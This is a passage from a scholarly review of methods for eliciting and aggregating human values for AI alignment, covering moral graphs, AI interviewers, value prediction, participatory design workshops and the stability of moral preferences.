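A values card is much more specific than a single word. The researchers' example is honesty, which can mean attending to the limits of the evidence, to how the other person might misunderstand you, or to whether your words feel true to yourself. "Fairness" could be divided in the same way. One housing officer might look at who has waited longest, and another at who would suffer most from waiting another month. A card therefore grounds a value in words, but a person or a model still has to judge whether a given response fits it.

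The researchers then built the moral graph:

1. They merged cards that expressed the same value, which left 85.
2. GPT-4 described morally relevant contexts in a few words, such as "when advising someone in distress".
3. For pairs of related values, GPT-4 wrote a story about a person who used to follow one value in that context and now follows the other.
4. Participants each read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser.
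5. If a majority said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context.

Here, a new value is "wiser" than an old one if it clarifies what was important about the old value or balances that value with something else that matters.

Because every arrow belongs to a context, the same value can win in one situation and lose in another. Here is an invented example for a food bank:

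| Context | Less wise | Wiser |
|---|---|---|
| When the queue is long and food may run out today | Find out what each family needs | Give everyone the same, quickly |
| When planning next month's deliveries | Give everyone the same, quickly | Find out what each family needs |

A system using this graph would first identify the context and then look up the value. If it had instead averaged people's votes over both situations, the two values might have come out equal.

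Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method Google developed to rank web pages, to find the best value in each context. Suppose ten people agree that value A is wiser than value B, and four people agree that value D is wiser than A, and that each group is a majority of those asked. A simple vote count would rank A first, but PageRank ranks D first because it passes A's support on to D.

The researchers wanted this effect because it can give weight to relevant experience without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are. "Informed autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As more people voted, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count. This result covers only one value in one scenario, and PageRank would give the same boost to four people who were mistaken.

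Of the participants surveyed after the process, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the researchers' own account of the project, Republicans and Democrats who had voted for different values often agreed that a third value was wiser than either.

One result seems to count against the idea that values depend on context. Participants saw values from their own scenario mixed with values from the other two, and selected those they thought would be wise to apply in their own. They selected 38.2% of the values from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations, but it could also mean that many cards are too general to show how advice about an abortion should differ from advice about a child's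 homework.

### Does the interviewer steer the answers?

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people's votes. GPT-4 selected the values to compare and wrote stories that made moving from one value to the other seem like a gain in wisdom. A good check would be to show other participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If a majority found that person wiser too, the votes would mostly reflect how well GPT-4 writes.

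An interviewer's questions can also influence the answers. *SparkMe* (2026), which describes an AI interviewer, defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, contains presuppositions or evaluates what the interviewee said. By this definition, asking whether it is ethical to steal bread for a starving child is leading if the interviewee has not mentioned children.

Such questions are useful because they bring up considerations that people had not thought of. But a system goes wrong if it treats every consideration a person agrees with as that person's own priority. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Full-Stack Alignment* that after a long conversation it is hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. An interviewer could reduce this problem by starting with open questions and recording who first mentioned each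 consideration.

The best evidence that a neutral conversation can shift people's values comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), an experiment with 200 US adults. Participants advised people facing real dilemmas and completed a standard values questionnaire after each one. Before giving their second piece of advice, most participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models not to recommend an action or promote any value. A control group read a fixed text of considerations generated by the same models.

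People who had talked to a model gave personal values more importance relative to social ones than the control group did. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and came mainly from values about personal success and power. Equality is one of the questionnaire's social values, so a survey taken straight after such a conversation could understate its relative importance to people. The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma.

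The models in this experiment helped people think through a decision, which involves suggesting considerations, so an interviewer that only asks "why?" may well have less effect. But we can't rely on participants to notice an influence, because their opinions of the models did not predict how far their values shifted. This makes it less reassuring that respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* rated their interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality.

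Li and colleagues also looked for steering but found none. Participants who had been interviewed judged the test cases much like those who had only written a paragraph. But comparing group averages can miss an influence that pushes people in opposite directions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed defence spending with a chatbot that framed the same facts in terms of either pacifism or economic conservatism. People tended to move towards the chatbot's position if the framing matched their values, and away from it if the framing conflicted with them.

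### Predicting people's values

Interviews take up people's time, so some researchers have models predict values from existing information. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied 20 people who had chatted with an AI companion for a month. A model used these chats to predict how each person would answer a values questionnaire. Its predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, but it tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

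By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. People may find a description of themselves convincing even when it is partly wrong, so a system shouldn't treat their approval as proof that it has their values right.

Some of the errors may come from the models' own leanings. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of Americans on 116 short moral scenarios. Most models gave more weight to care and fairness, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than the Americans did. If a model relies on these leanings when it doesn't know what stakeholders value, it will make them seem more concerned about fairness than they are.

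Predictions may also be worse for people outside the West. In an article for the news site PsyPost, Dolan (2026) describes research showing that models overestimate the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimate those of non-Western ones. A model could therefore mislead an aid agency that used it to predict how villagers think food should be distributed fairly.

Models can stand in for people more accurately when they have more information about each person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. A model then read each transcript and answered questions from a large US opinion survey as that person would. It gave the person's actual answer about 69% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers only 81% of the time two weeks later, so the model was about 85% as accurate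 as they were. When it had only a demographic description of each person, it was 71% as accurate. Similarly, Jakesch and colleagues found that personal characteristics explained little of how important people considered fairness.

Moral judgements seem harder to simulate than other preferences. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented people with different backgrounds. It simulated human answers well on which articles people would want to read and which email addresses should count as valid, but not on when it is acceptable to steal bread. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to check this against real people's answers for each new topic.

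### Groups without disagreement

Even if a model gets a group's average right, its answers may not show how much the members disagree. Suppose 100 tenants rate from 0 to 10 how much a housing scheme should favour need over waiting time. Half answer 2 and half answer 8. A model that answers 5 for every tenant has the correct average, but no tenant holds that view. A housing office that relied on the model would expect everyone to accept a compromise that nobody liked.

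Real models make a milder version of this mistake. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people. When models answered as members of a demographic group, their answers varied less than those of real members and tended to resemble what outsiders think the group believes.

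This would undermine the methods for combining value systems described earlier. The algorithm of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues can't find several groups of travellers if every simulated traveller has the same preferences. An egalitarian rule can't protect the person furthest from the result if the model leaves that person out. It helps somewhat to ask a model what share of a group would give each answer, instead of having it answer as one member at a time. But models tend to predict people's moral judgements worst when people disagree, which is when a survey would be most useful.

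Long questionnaires are also a problem for simulated respondents because a model's earlier answers can affect its later ones, an effect that *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines. People show order effects too, but a model's order effects can vary with its version and instructions. A simulated panel's values could therefore appear to change after a software update, even though no stakeholder has changed their mind.

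Simulated stakeholders can still help researchers find confusing questions before a real survey. They are a poor substitute for the survey itself, partly because people have a claim to be consulted on decisions that affect them, which even a perfect prediction of their answers would not satisfy.

### Values in conversations with assistants

People also express values when they use AI assistants for everyday tasks. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied conversations with Claude, an assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They sampled 700,000 conversations at random from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply required interpretation, not just facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude rather than a person read the conversations and labelled the values. It found 3,307 different values in its own replies and 2,483 in users' messages.

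Many of the values depended on the task. Claude's replies expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology. Autonomy also took different forms, appearing as "patient autonomy" in healthcare, "team autonomy" at work and "learner autonomy" in education.

To measure how closely a value is linked to a task, the researchers compared the observed number of cases O with the number E that they would expect if the two were unrelated:

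r = (O − E) / √[E × (1 − share of the value) × (1 − share of the task)]

For example, suppose there are 10,000 labels, of which 500 are "healthy boundaries" and 1,000 come from relationship advice. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 50 labels to fall in both groups. If 150 do, then r is 100/√(50 × 0.95 × 0.9), or about 15, far above the study's threshold of 4.33. Yet "healthy boundaries" makes up only 15% of the labels in relationship advice. A high r means that a value is unusually common in a task, not necessarily that it is the most important value there.

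These results mainly describe Claude and give much less evidence of what its users would endorse. The researchers recorded both stated and implied values for Claude, but only explicitly stated ones for users, partly for privacy. By this standard, 55% of the conversations contained no user values.

A stated value may also reflect the task rather than the person. The most common user value was "authenticity", which appeared most often when people were creating marketing content, writing fiction or working on career materials. Someone who asks for an authentic-sounding advertisement may only want to increase sales. To find out whether they value authenticity, we would have to know what they would give up for it, which a request for help with an advertisement rarely reveals.

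Users may also pick up values from the assistant. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value in 20% of cases. Huang and colleagues did not record who expressed the value first, so some users may have been repeating Claude. They acknowledge that conversations alone can't fully determine people's underlying values. The people most affected by a decision may also not be in the conversation. For example, if a bank employee asks an assistant for an efficient way to screen loan applications, the applicants have no chance to mention fairness.

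### Can comparisons between outputs express values?

Developers often train assistants on comparisons, in which people see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the assistant learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This method assumes that what people prefer is a good guide to what they value.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, rejects this assumption. According to the summary in Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), the paper objects that preferences can be fleeting or superficial, and that they belong to individuals, while an AI system often has a role that affects many people. It recommends that the people affected agree on norms for each role. In a hospital, for example, nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and doctors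 on an accurate diagnosis. Pooling their preferences could produce a system that serves neither role well.

Edelman and colleagues add that a preference does not include the reasons behind it. When communities disagree about free speech, a ranking shows who wants more of it but omits the arguments that might change people's minds.

Values written down as text are still open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing for the sake of the student's education, or explaining the material. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and how values relate to one another. The moral graph is one of their main examples.

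Comparisons have practical advantages, though. A person can choose between two replies in seconds without a theory of what values are. Researchers can also easily test a reward model by checking whether it predicts comparisons they set aside. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that comparison-based training has worked for very large models. By contrast, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on their graph, so its effect on an assistant's behaviour is unknown.

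But a model can predict choices accurately while getting the values behind them wrong, as happened with the simulated Shanghai drivers. For example, a reward model might predict which reply people choose because it has learned that they like confident language.

Thick models also carry a risk because somebody has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues would leave out "acquiring wealth", for example, because it is only a means to other ends. For the resident who supported solar panels to lower the energy bill, money was also a means, perhaps to heating the house. An interviewer could ask what the money is for, but if it simply discarded the answer about the bill, the system would overlook the concerns of people who can't afford to ignore costs.

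The two sides are closer than they appear, since the moral graph also relies on comparisons. Participants compare values in a described context, which makes their answers easier to interpret than a choice between two chatbot replies that differ in length, tone and accuracy. Yaghini and colleagues did something similar when they used a theory of equal opportunity to decide which defendants people should compare. Researchers can therefore learn about values from comparisons designed to separate one value from another, but to design them they need some idea of what the values are.

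Researchers could settle part of the dispute by collecting both kinds of evidence from the same people. Each person would compare pairs of replies and be interviewed about their values, with equal time for each task. Half would do the comparisons first, and half the interview. A model would then use each record separately to predict how the person judges cases in a domain that neither record covered. If interviews capture people's reasons, their advantage over comparisons should be greatest in the new domain, where patterns in earlier choices are least likely to hold.

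## Workshops and case studies with the people affected

After an interview, someone other than the interviewee usually decides what the answers mean for the system. Workshops and longer case studies can involve participants in this decision too. With a researcher's help, they work out what a value should require of a particular system, and they can object if the resulting rule isn't what they meant.

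### Value sensitive design

Many such projects build on value sensitive design, an approach that considers human values throughout the design of a technology. It combines these kinds of investigation:

- Conceptual: who are the stakeholders, and which values are at stake?
- Empirical: what do these people experience, and what matters most to them?
- Technical: which design choices help or harm those values?

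The approach distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect ones, who rarely use it but are affected by it. For example, a bank employee who runs credit-rating software is a direct stakeholder, and the loan applicant is an indirect one.

A value hierarchy is one way to turn a value into a design. The top level is a value, such as patient well-being. The middle level contains norms for the context, such as minimizing shortness of breath, and the bottom level contains requirements that engineers can implement, such as an app that calculates the risk of an attack.

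Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, compiled a list of values and criteria, largely from published documents on AI ethics. They arrange the values in a circle, with related values side by side and conflicting ones, such as privacy and explainability, on opposite sides. Because some criteria rule each other out, Yurrita and colleagues want people with different standpoints to negotiate over them, instead of leaving the choice to machine learning specialists. The documents provide a starting list, but they don't settle decisions in particular settings, such as when a lung patient should see a doctor.

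### An app for lung patients

Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, tried to answer that kind of question in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025). Their test case was Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The app estimates the risk of a flare-up from a questionnaire and from measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. Its advice ranges from breathing techniques to contacting a doctor immediately, and it has to be cautious enough to protect patients without sending so many to the doctor that waiting rooms fill up.

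The researchers held these meetings:

| Meeting | Who came | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Focus group | A GP, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two COPD patients | Described their experiences and dilemmas |
| Naming values | Three people from the researchers' own institute | Discussed three invented scenarios |
| Specifying values | A pharmacist, a paediatric nurse, and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD | Decided what advice the app may give |

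The scenarios came from the dilemmas in the focus group. At the second meeting, participants wrote down their thoughts alone and then discussed them. They found it hard to name values and mostly told personal stories. The facilitator translated these stories into value terms and checked the wording with participants where possible, and the researchers sorted the rest afterwards. This produced ten values, including autonomy, well-being, privacy, fairness and pressure on healthcare.

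The participants disagreed about whether it is fair for the app to send a smoker with severe symptoms to the doctor more often than a non-smoker who lives healthily but might also like an occasional visit. One participant said that smoking is private and that the app should not discriminate by lifestyle. Another replied that an app that ignores smoking may treat only the symptoms and not the cause.

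The researchers did not pursue this question. To save time, they took only autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare to the next meeting, so nobody specified fairness.

For each of these values, the researchers had collected measurable "contributors" from the literature, such as pain and stress for well-being. The last meeting worked like this:

1. Each participant picked the contributor cards that seemed relevant, and the group agreed on three.
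2. The group ranked them on a board, leaving larger gaps where one mattered much more than the next.
3. Each contributor had a scale with five levels. The group put coloured chips on every level to show which advice was acceptable there: home care without medication, medication, or contacting a professional today.
4. The group then considered combinations and exceptions.

The chips are close to a usable criterion. In an earlier trial, for example, participants decided that moderate pain normally calls for medication. But if the patient hardly follows the prescribed treatment, the app should recommend a doctor, who can find out why.

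The prepared cards included pain but not shortness of breath, which is a far more typical symptom of COPD. The participants added it on a blank card and used the urgency scale for it, because it had no scale of its own. The two patients from the focus group could probably have pointed out that it was missing if the researchers had shown them the cards.

The paper also contradicts itself about the group's choice. It lists lifestyle among the final three contributors, but later explains that the group left lifestyle out because it overlapped with sticking to the treatment. A developer would need to know which is right, since a rule about lifestyle affects smokers directly.

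When contributors pointed to different advice, the participants wanted the app to follow the most cautious advice. Under this rule, a single bad score can decide the advice, unlike in the weighted sums of the formal models. The rule could also send many people to the doctor. If each of the three contributors independently called for a doctor in 20% of patients, the app would send 49% of patients there.

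That is hard to reconcile with reducing pressure on healthcare, one of the values the workshop was supposed to specify. The participants said a staff shortage should not limit anyone's care, but they also assumed that shortages are uncommon for COPD, and one noted that cancer would be entirely different. The rule therefore depends on a belief about hospitals that the chips don't record.

Ziegfeld and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of their method, not as a finished policy for the app. They leave open how to turn the discussions into a mathematical model, and they want to repeat the workshops with more representative participants.

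### Fairness in credit ratings

The researchers behind *I think this is fair* gave people who might apply for a loan the decisions that AI specialists usually make. They recruited 30 people without training in AI and met each of them in person for nearly two hours. The system rated applicants' credit as good or bad, using a German dataset of 1,000 people with 20 features each. Every participant did these tasks:

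1. Choose the features on which the system should not discriminate, and rank them.
2. Choose a fairness criterion for each feature, or describe a new one, and set the largest deviation from perfect fairness that they would accept.
3. Rank the pairs of features and criteria again.

The analysis covers 26 participants. Their choices differed from common practice:

| | Common practice among specialists | Participants |
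|---|---|---|
| Features | Age, gender and foreign worker status | Six on average, often including telephone registration (15 people), dependants (12) and the purpose of the loan (10) |
| Criteria | Often one criterion for every feature, with demographic parity among the most common | Several criteria for most people, and demographic parity for nobody |
| Accepted deviation | 10% or 20% | Mostly below 6% |

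The most popular criterion was counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's rating stay the same if only the feature in question changes. Participants often chose it for age and for whether an applicant had given a telephone number. One participant called the latter "just nonsense" as a basis for a decision. For dependants, some wanted to compare only people who were alike in other relevant ways, such as income or savings.

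Demographic parity had been by far the best match in the experiments by Srivastava and colleagues. Both the domain and the study design may help explain the difference. The people judging credit ratings could choose criteria about individuals, read explanations of each criterion and see the calculations, so they had less reason to rely on a simple count.

The strict limits on unfairness are weaker evidence, because participants could set them without giving up any accuracy in return. The limits may also be impractical. The system's test data contained 200 applicants, and in a group of 20, a single decision changes the approval rate by five percentage points. One decision could therefore push a system past the average limit of 3.2% that participants set for foreign workers under equalised odds.

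The researchers left four of the 30 participants out of the analysis because they judged fairness by whether the system used information that shows if someone can repay, such as existing credits, and paid little attention to how its results differed between groups. The researchers also left out some answers from three others, who wanted to keep certain features out of the system. This kept the analysis consistent, but it removed a view that turned out to be common when people could express it.

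### From a notion to a formula

Much of the same team then let people build their own criteria. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people what fairness meant to them before showing them any standard criteria. The participants then looked through the features, considered who might suffer from bias and decided whom to protect. Thirteen put themselves in other people's position, while five drew on their own disadvantages, including one who had been rejected for being an immigrant.

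Next, the researchers explained eight standard criteria as examples. Participants used a computer tool to turn their notions into formulas, with a researcher's help, and saw at once how the credit system scored. They produced 47 criteria:

| Type of criterion | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| A standard criterion for the system's results | 15 | 8 |
| Several standard criteria that must all hold | 8 | 6 |
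| A new criterion for the results | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the system decides | 18 | 12 |

Two-thirds of the participants wrote a rule about how the system decides, the kind of view the earlier study had set aside. Even when people used standard criteria unchanged, they applied them mostly to features the law doesn't protect. One participant, for example, wanted people in unskilled jobs who had good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as others with good credit.

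In metric elicitation, researchers choose the form of the formula and participants' answers determine its weights. These participants chose the form as well. But a formula can be satisfied by systems that its author would probably reject:

| What the participant's formula requires | A system that could still pass |
|---|---|
| Gender, foreign worker status and telephone are not among the inputs | One that picks up gender indirectly from other inputs |
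| Savings and credit history count, gender and age don't, and credit history has the largest weight | One that counts savings against the applicant |
| Among people with bad credit and short loans, foreign and other workers are equally likely to get a good rating | One that wrongly rejects far more foreign workers with good credit |
| The system gives few people with good credit a bad rating | One that makes all these mistakes in the same group |

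For savings, the second formula only requires a nonzero weight, so a negative weight satisfies it. The formula also compares the weights themselves rather than their absolute values. If credit history has a weight of 0.5 and another feature has −2, credit history counts as the most important feature.

In the last case, suppose 1,000 applicants have good credit and 50 of them are foreign workers. A system that rejects those 50 and accepts the rest has an error rate of only 5%.

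The third formula has a more ordinary problem. According to the paper's text, the participant meant loans of up to one year, but the printed formula allows durations of up to 24, which in this dataset means 24 months. Either the text or the formula could be wrong. A participant who approved the sentence might not notice that the formula differs from it.

Translating a participant's view into a formula can also add a requirement. One participant said that two people who are identical except for gender should get the same prediction, which is counterfactual fairness, but the final formula also required demographic parity. If women in the data have lower savings on average, a system can meet the first requirement and fail the second. The participant may have thought further and wanted both, or may have added demographic parity because it was on the list of examples.

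The tool limited what people could write. It could not exclude a feature from the system's training, which ten of the 47 criteria required, so the researchers wrote code for these during the sessions. If participants had used the tool alone at home, the most common kind of rule they invented would have been missing from the results.

It would also make sense to show people systems that satisfy their formula but behave badly, like those in the table. Someone who had only asked to keep wrongful rejections low could then add that the mistakes must not be concentrated in one group. This takes more time, but it checks the meaning of the whole formula, not just whether the participant understands its parts.

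### A food charity's allocation rule

An older project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), had already combined people's models into one allocation rule. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees chose a recipient for each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day, and often chose whatever was convenient.

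As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. On average, an organisation in this group received more than nine times as many donations as one outside it.

The project started with three employees of the charity, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Each participant who went through the whole process built a model of how the charity should choose:

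1. The researchers took factors from earlier interviews. People had mentioned distance most often, along with signs of need such as poverty and poor access to food. The researchers kept the factors that came up most and had reliable data.
2. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, and an algorithm learned how much weight each person gave to every factor.
3. Those who wanted to could also set the weights directly. If their views changed as a result, they answered new comparisons.
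4. Participants looked at the models and example decisions, and chose the model that represented them best.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that many participants in the same collaboration answered up to 100 comparisons, and that their models predicted about 90% of their choices.

Need, equality and distance can each favour a different recipient. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but may help the people who need it least. Choosing by need can mean longer drives, and the charity must find volunteers willing to make them. Choosing by equality favours the organisations that have gone longest without a donation.

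For every donation, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the system adds up the rankings with a Borda count, which gives more points for higher places. In this invented example with three recipients, first place earns two points and second place one:

| | Pantry nearby | Shelter in a poor area | Club that has waited longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that puts distance first | 2 | 1 | 0 |
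| Model that puts need first | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Model that puts equality first | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The shelter wins because no model ranks it last. The system shows the employees its recommendations, with each option's score and its average rank in every stakeholder group, and the employees make the decision.

When Lee and colleagues tested the combined rule on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the employees had, giving more to recipients with greater need, without increasing the distance that donations travelled. A test on old records can't show whether volunteers would accept the new journeys, but the result suggests that much of the inequality wasn't necessary to keep drives short.

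Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the employees made decisions. Participants trusted the final rule and considered it fair. Lee and colleagues caution that the way people build a model may influence the views it records.

The factors deserve as much attention as the weights. One participating food pantry served 500 people a month from neighbourhoods with a poverty rate of 5%, the lowest listed for any organisation. A rule that measured need by this rate alone would rank the pantry last, although people who rely on a food pantry are hardly typical of their neighbours.

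Other projects have taken up the idea of letting people build an allocation rule. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the vote from WeBuildAI as one way to govern AI systems built from many people's contributions. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a citizens' committee defined categories that became part of the rule for funding local projects. Afterwards, each participant received a receipt showing how the rule had spent their share of a virtual budget. People can object to a concrete result like this more easily than they can judge a formula.

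### Who is invited

The people who eat the donated food did not take part in WeBuildAI. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. These staff may know very well how hungry their clients are, but a client might care most about whether the food arrives on a day when they can collect it, which none of the main factors measures.

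The researchers recruited volunteers by email, and all but one of those who came were white. Participation then fell over time. All three employees completed every individual session, but only two of the six donors did. A group whose members drop out loses influence over the rule, whatever its stake in the result, unless the designers give each group a fixed share of the vote.

Leaving a group out can bias the result in a predictable direction. The project included volunteers who want shorter drives but not people who live far from any donor, so it was more likely to underestimate the importance of need than that of distance. The staff of pantries in poor areas could only partly correct this, because they also want to secure food for their own organisations.

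Organisations that protect citizens can sometimes speak for people who are hard to reach. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a municipal system, the researchers invited ombudsmen and civil society organisations as well as city staff. An ombudsman has seen many kinds of harm and is used to challenging officials, but may know less about people who never complain.

The 30 participants in the 2025 credit study represented ten nationalities, and 27 of them were between 20 and 40 years old. This may have influenced which features they wanted to protect. Twenty-one of the 26 people in the analysis selected foreign worker status, and a group of older people who had never moved abroad might well have selected it less often.

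Recruiting through personal contacts is less of a problem when the system serves a narrow group. For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 researchers through their own academic networks for workshops on language models as research assistants. The participants were users or potential users of such systems. By contrast, the three TNO employees who named the values for the COPD app were not among the patients or professionals it was meant for.

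### Power in the room

People who attend may still have little influence over what the group discusses. At TNO, the researchers chose responsibility as the theme of the scenarios and later decided which values to specify. A participant who cared most about fairness to smokers could not bring that subject back into the discussion. Inviting a patient to the last meeting would not have changed this unless the patient could also choose the values.

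Differences in status matter too. In a group that has to agree on three cards, a nurse may hesitate to contradict a doctor. Ziegfeld and colleagues had participants choose cards alone before the group discussion, which at least recorded their first opinions. The doctor with COPD contributed a patient's experience, but also had medical training and the confidence to question a treatment, which many patients lack.

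Recipient organisations in Pittsburgh depended on the charity whose employees sent the invitations. The individual sessions made it easier to speak freely, though a pantry manager might still have avoided criticising the people who supply the food. Lee and colleagues report that participants became more sympathetic to the charity, perhaps because they learned how difficult its decisions are. But sympathy can also make people less willing to complain, so this finding doesn't show that the rule treats them well.

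Workshop facilitators can influence a system's design through the words they choose to record what participants value. If a patient says that she is tired of explaining herself to doctors, the facilitator might write down "autonomy", "privacy" or "trust", and each would lead to a different design. Arzberger and colleagues started from people's own examples to make values easier to express. For two weeks before the workshop, participants kept a diary of AI responses that didn't fit the situation. They described most problems as unexpected answers or as failures of a task or a social exchange, and seldom as ethical violations. Some of their proposed solutions involved not using the AI at all, an option that a questionnaire about the AI's settings would leave out.

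Affected people can also start a project themselves. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes participation as a way for marginalised communities to challenge unequal power and build technology that benefits them. One of its examples is Turkopticon, a tool that Mechanical Turk workers use to evaluate their employers. In most of the studies above, by contrast, an institution or research team asks people to judge a system it has already chosen.

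*The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of taking part if they are repeatedly consulted without tangible results. If those who have been ignored before stop coming, the organisers of the next workshop will hear mainly from people who still trust them.

### What a small group can find

Critics can fairly object that three people, or even 26, don't represent a population. None of the 26 people in the analysis of the 2025 credit study chose demographic parity, but even if they had been a random sample, about 11% of the population could still prefer it.

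Small groups can find meanings that a survey would not have listed. For example, a questionnaire about pain would have missed shortness of breath, even with precise answers from thousands of COPD patients.

How well this works depends on the size of the group and on how common the view is. If a share p of the population holds a view, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen people holds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

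| Share who hold the view | 3 people | 18 people | 26 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 60% | 74% |
| 10% | 27% | 85% | 94% |
| 30% | 66% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

A group of eighteen is therefore likely to include someone with a fairly uncommon view, while a group of three could easily miss a view that almost a third of the population shares. These figures are optimistic because they assume that people say what they think and that everyone is equally likely to attend. If a recruitment method never reaches a food pantry's clients, inviting more people in the same way won't add their views.

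The reply therefore justifies using small groups to discover what a value might mean, but not to measure how many people agree. Researchers could hold workshops first, with separate groups for people who rarely attend, and then survey the population about the criteria they find. The survey should leave space for other answers in case the workshops missed something.

One person who knows COPD can establish, without a vote, that the app should ask about breathlessness, and others can check this against medical evidence. But well-informed people can disagree about how many extra miles a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood, and a handful of volunteers can't settle that for everyone else.

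## Tests of whether recorded preferences are faithful

A survey can show how common a view is only if people's answers reflect what they think. One round of answers can't establish that, so researchers compare a person's first answers with their answers on another day, with answers to a differently worded question, or with their own account of how they decided. Most of this work uses hypothetical choices about who should get a donated kidney or whom a self-driving car should spare.

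### The same choice on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people recruited online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 of these choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise.

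The larger of their two studies analysed answers from 52 people, who saw each repeated pair twice per session. Three of these pairs had an obvious answer, and the other three divided the participants. Stability, meaning how often a person chose the patient they favoured overall, was at least 99% for the obvious pairs but only 86% to 88% for the divisive ones. Five people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

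The stability figures are less reassuring than they look. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time and each answer is independent, two of her answers will differ 24% of the time, because either could be the exception. Stability also can't fall below 50%. Someone who chose by coin toss 20 times would score about 59% on average, since one patient would usually be picked more often by chance.

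In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) report a similar study of 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They departed from it least when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. About two thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed fewer than three sessions, and they may have been more or less consistent than those who stayed.

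### What predicts a changed answer

Participants took longer over their unusual answers, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain them. For one divisive pair, Boerstler and colleagues recorded an average of 13.7 seconds when people went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either. One of the pairs with an obvious choice differed on all five features, as the divisive pairs did, but its stability was 99%.

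The closeness of the decision was the best predictor of whether a person's answers were stable. The researchers estimated each person's weights and used them to score both patients. On the divisive pairs, stability rose with the gap between the scores (a correlation of 0.43). The logistic choice model predicts this pattern, so much of the instability is compatible with fixed values and some noise.

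Close calls are also the most informative questions, because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. The binary search in metric elicitation, for example, moves toward comparisons between systems the person finds almost equally good. Methods that ask fewer questions this way therefore rely on the answers people are least likely to repeat if asked again.

### How far the fitted models moved

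Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient across all 5.76 million possible pairs. These are the average results for random forests, which combine many decision trees:

| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two different participants | 73.4% |
| Two sessions of the same participant | 79.6% |
| Two sessions of a simulated person who never breaks a fixed rule | 88.6% |

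Models of the perfectly consistent person disagreed 11% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule. The remaining disagreement, about nine percentage points, may come from the participants.

People agreed with themselves only six points more than with strangers, and the gap would probably be wider with equal amounts of data. The comparison between strangers used models built from all of each person's sessions, which had less estimation error than the single-session models used to compare people with themselves.

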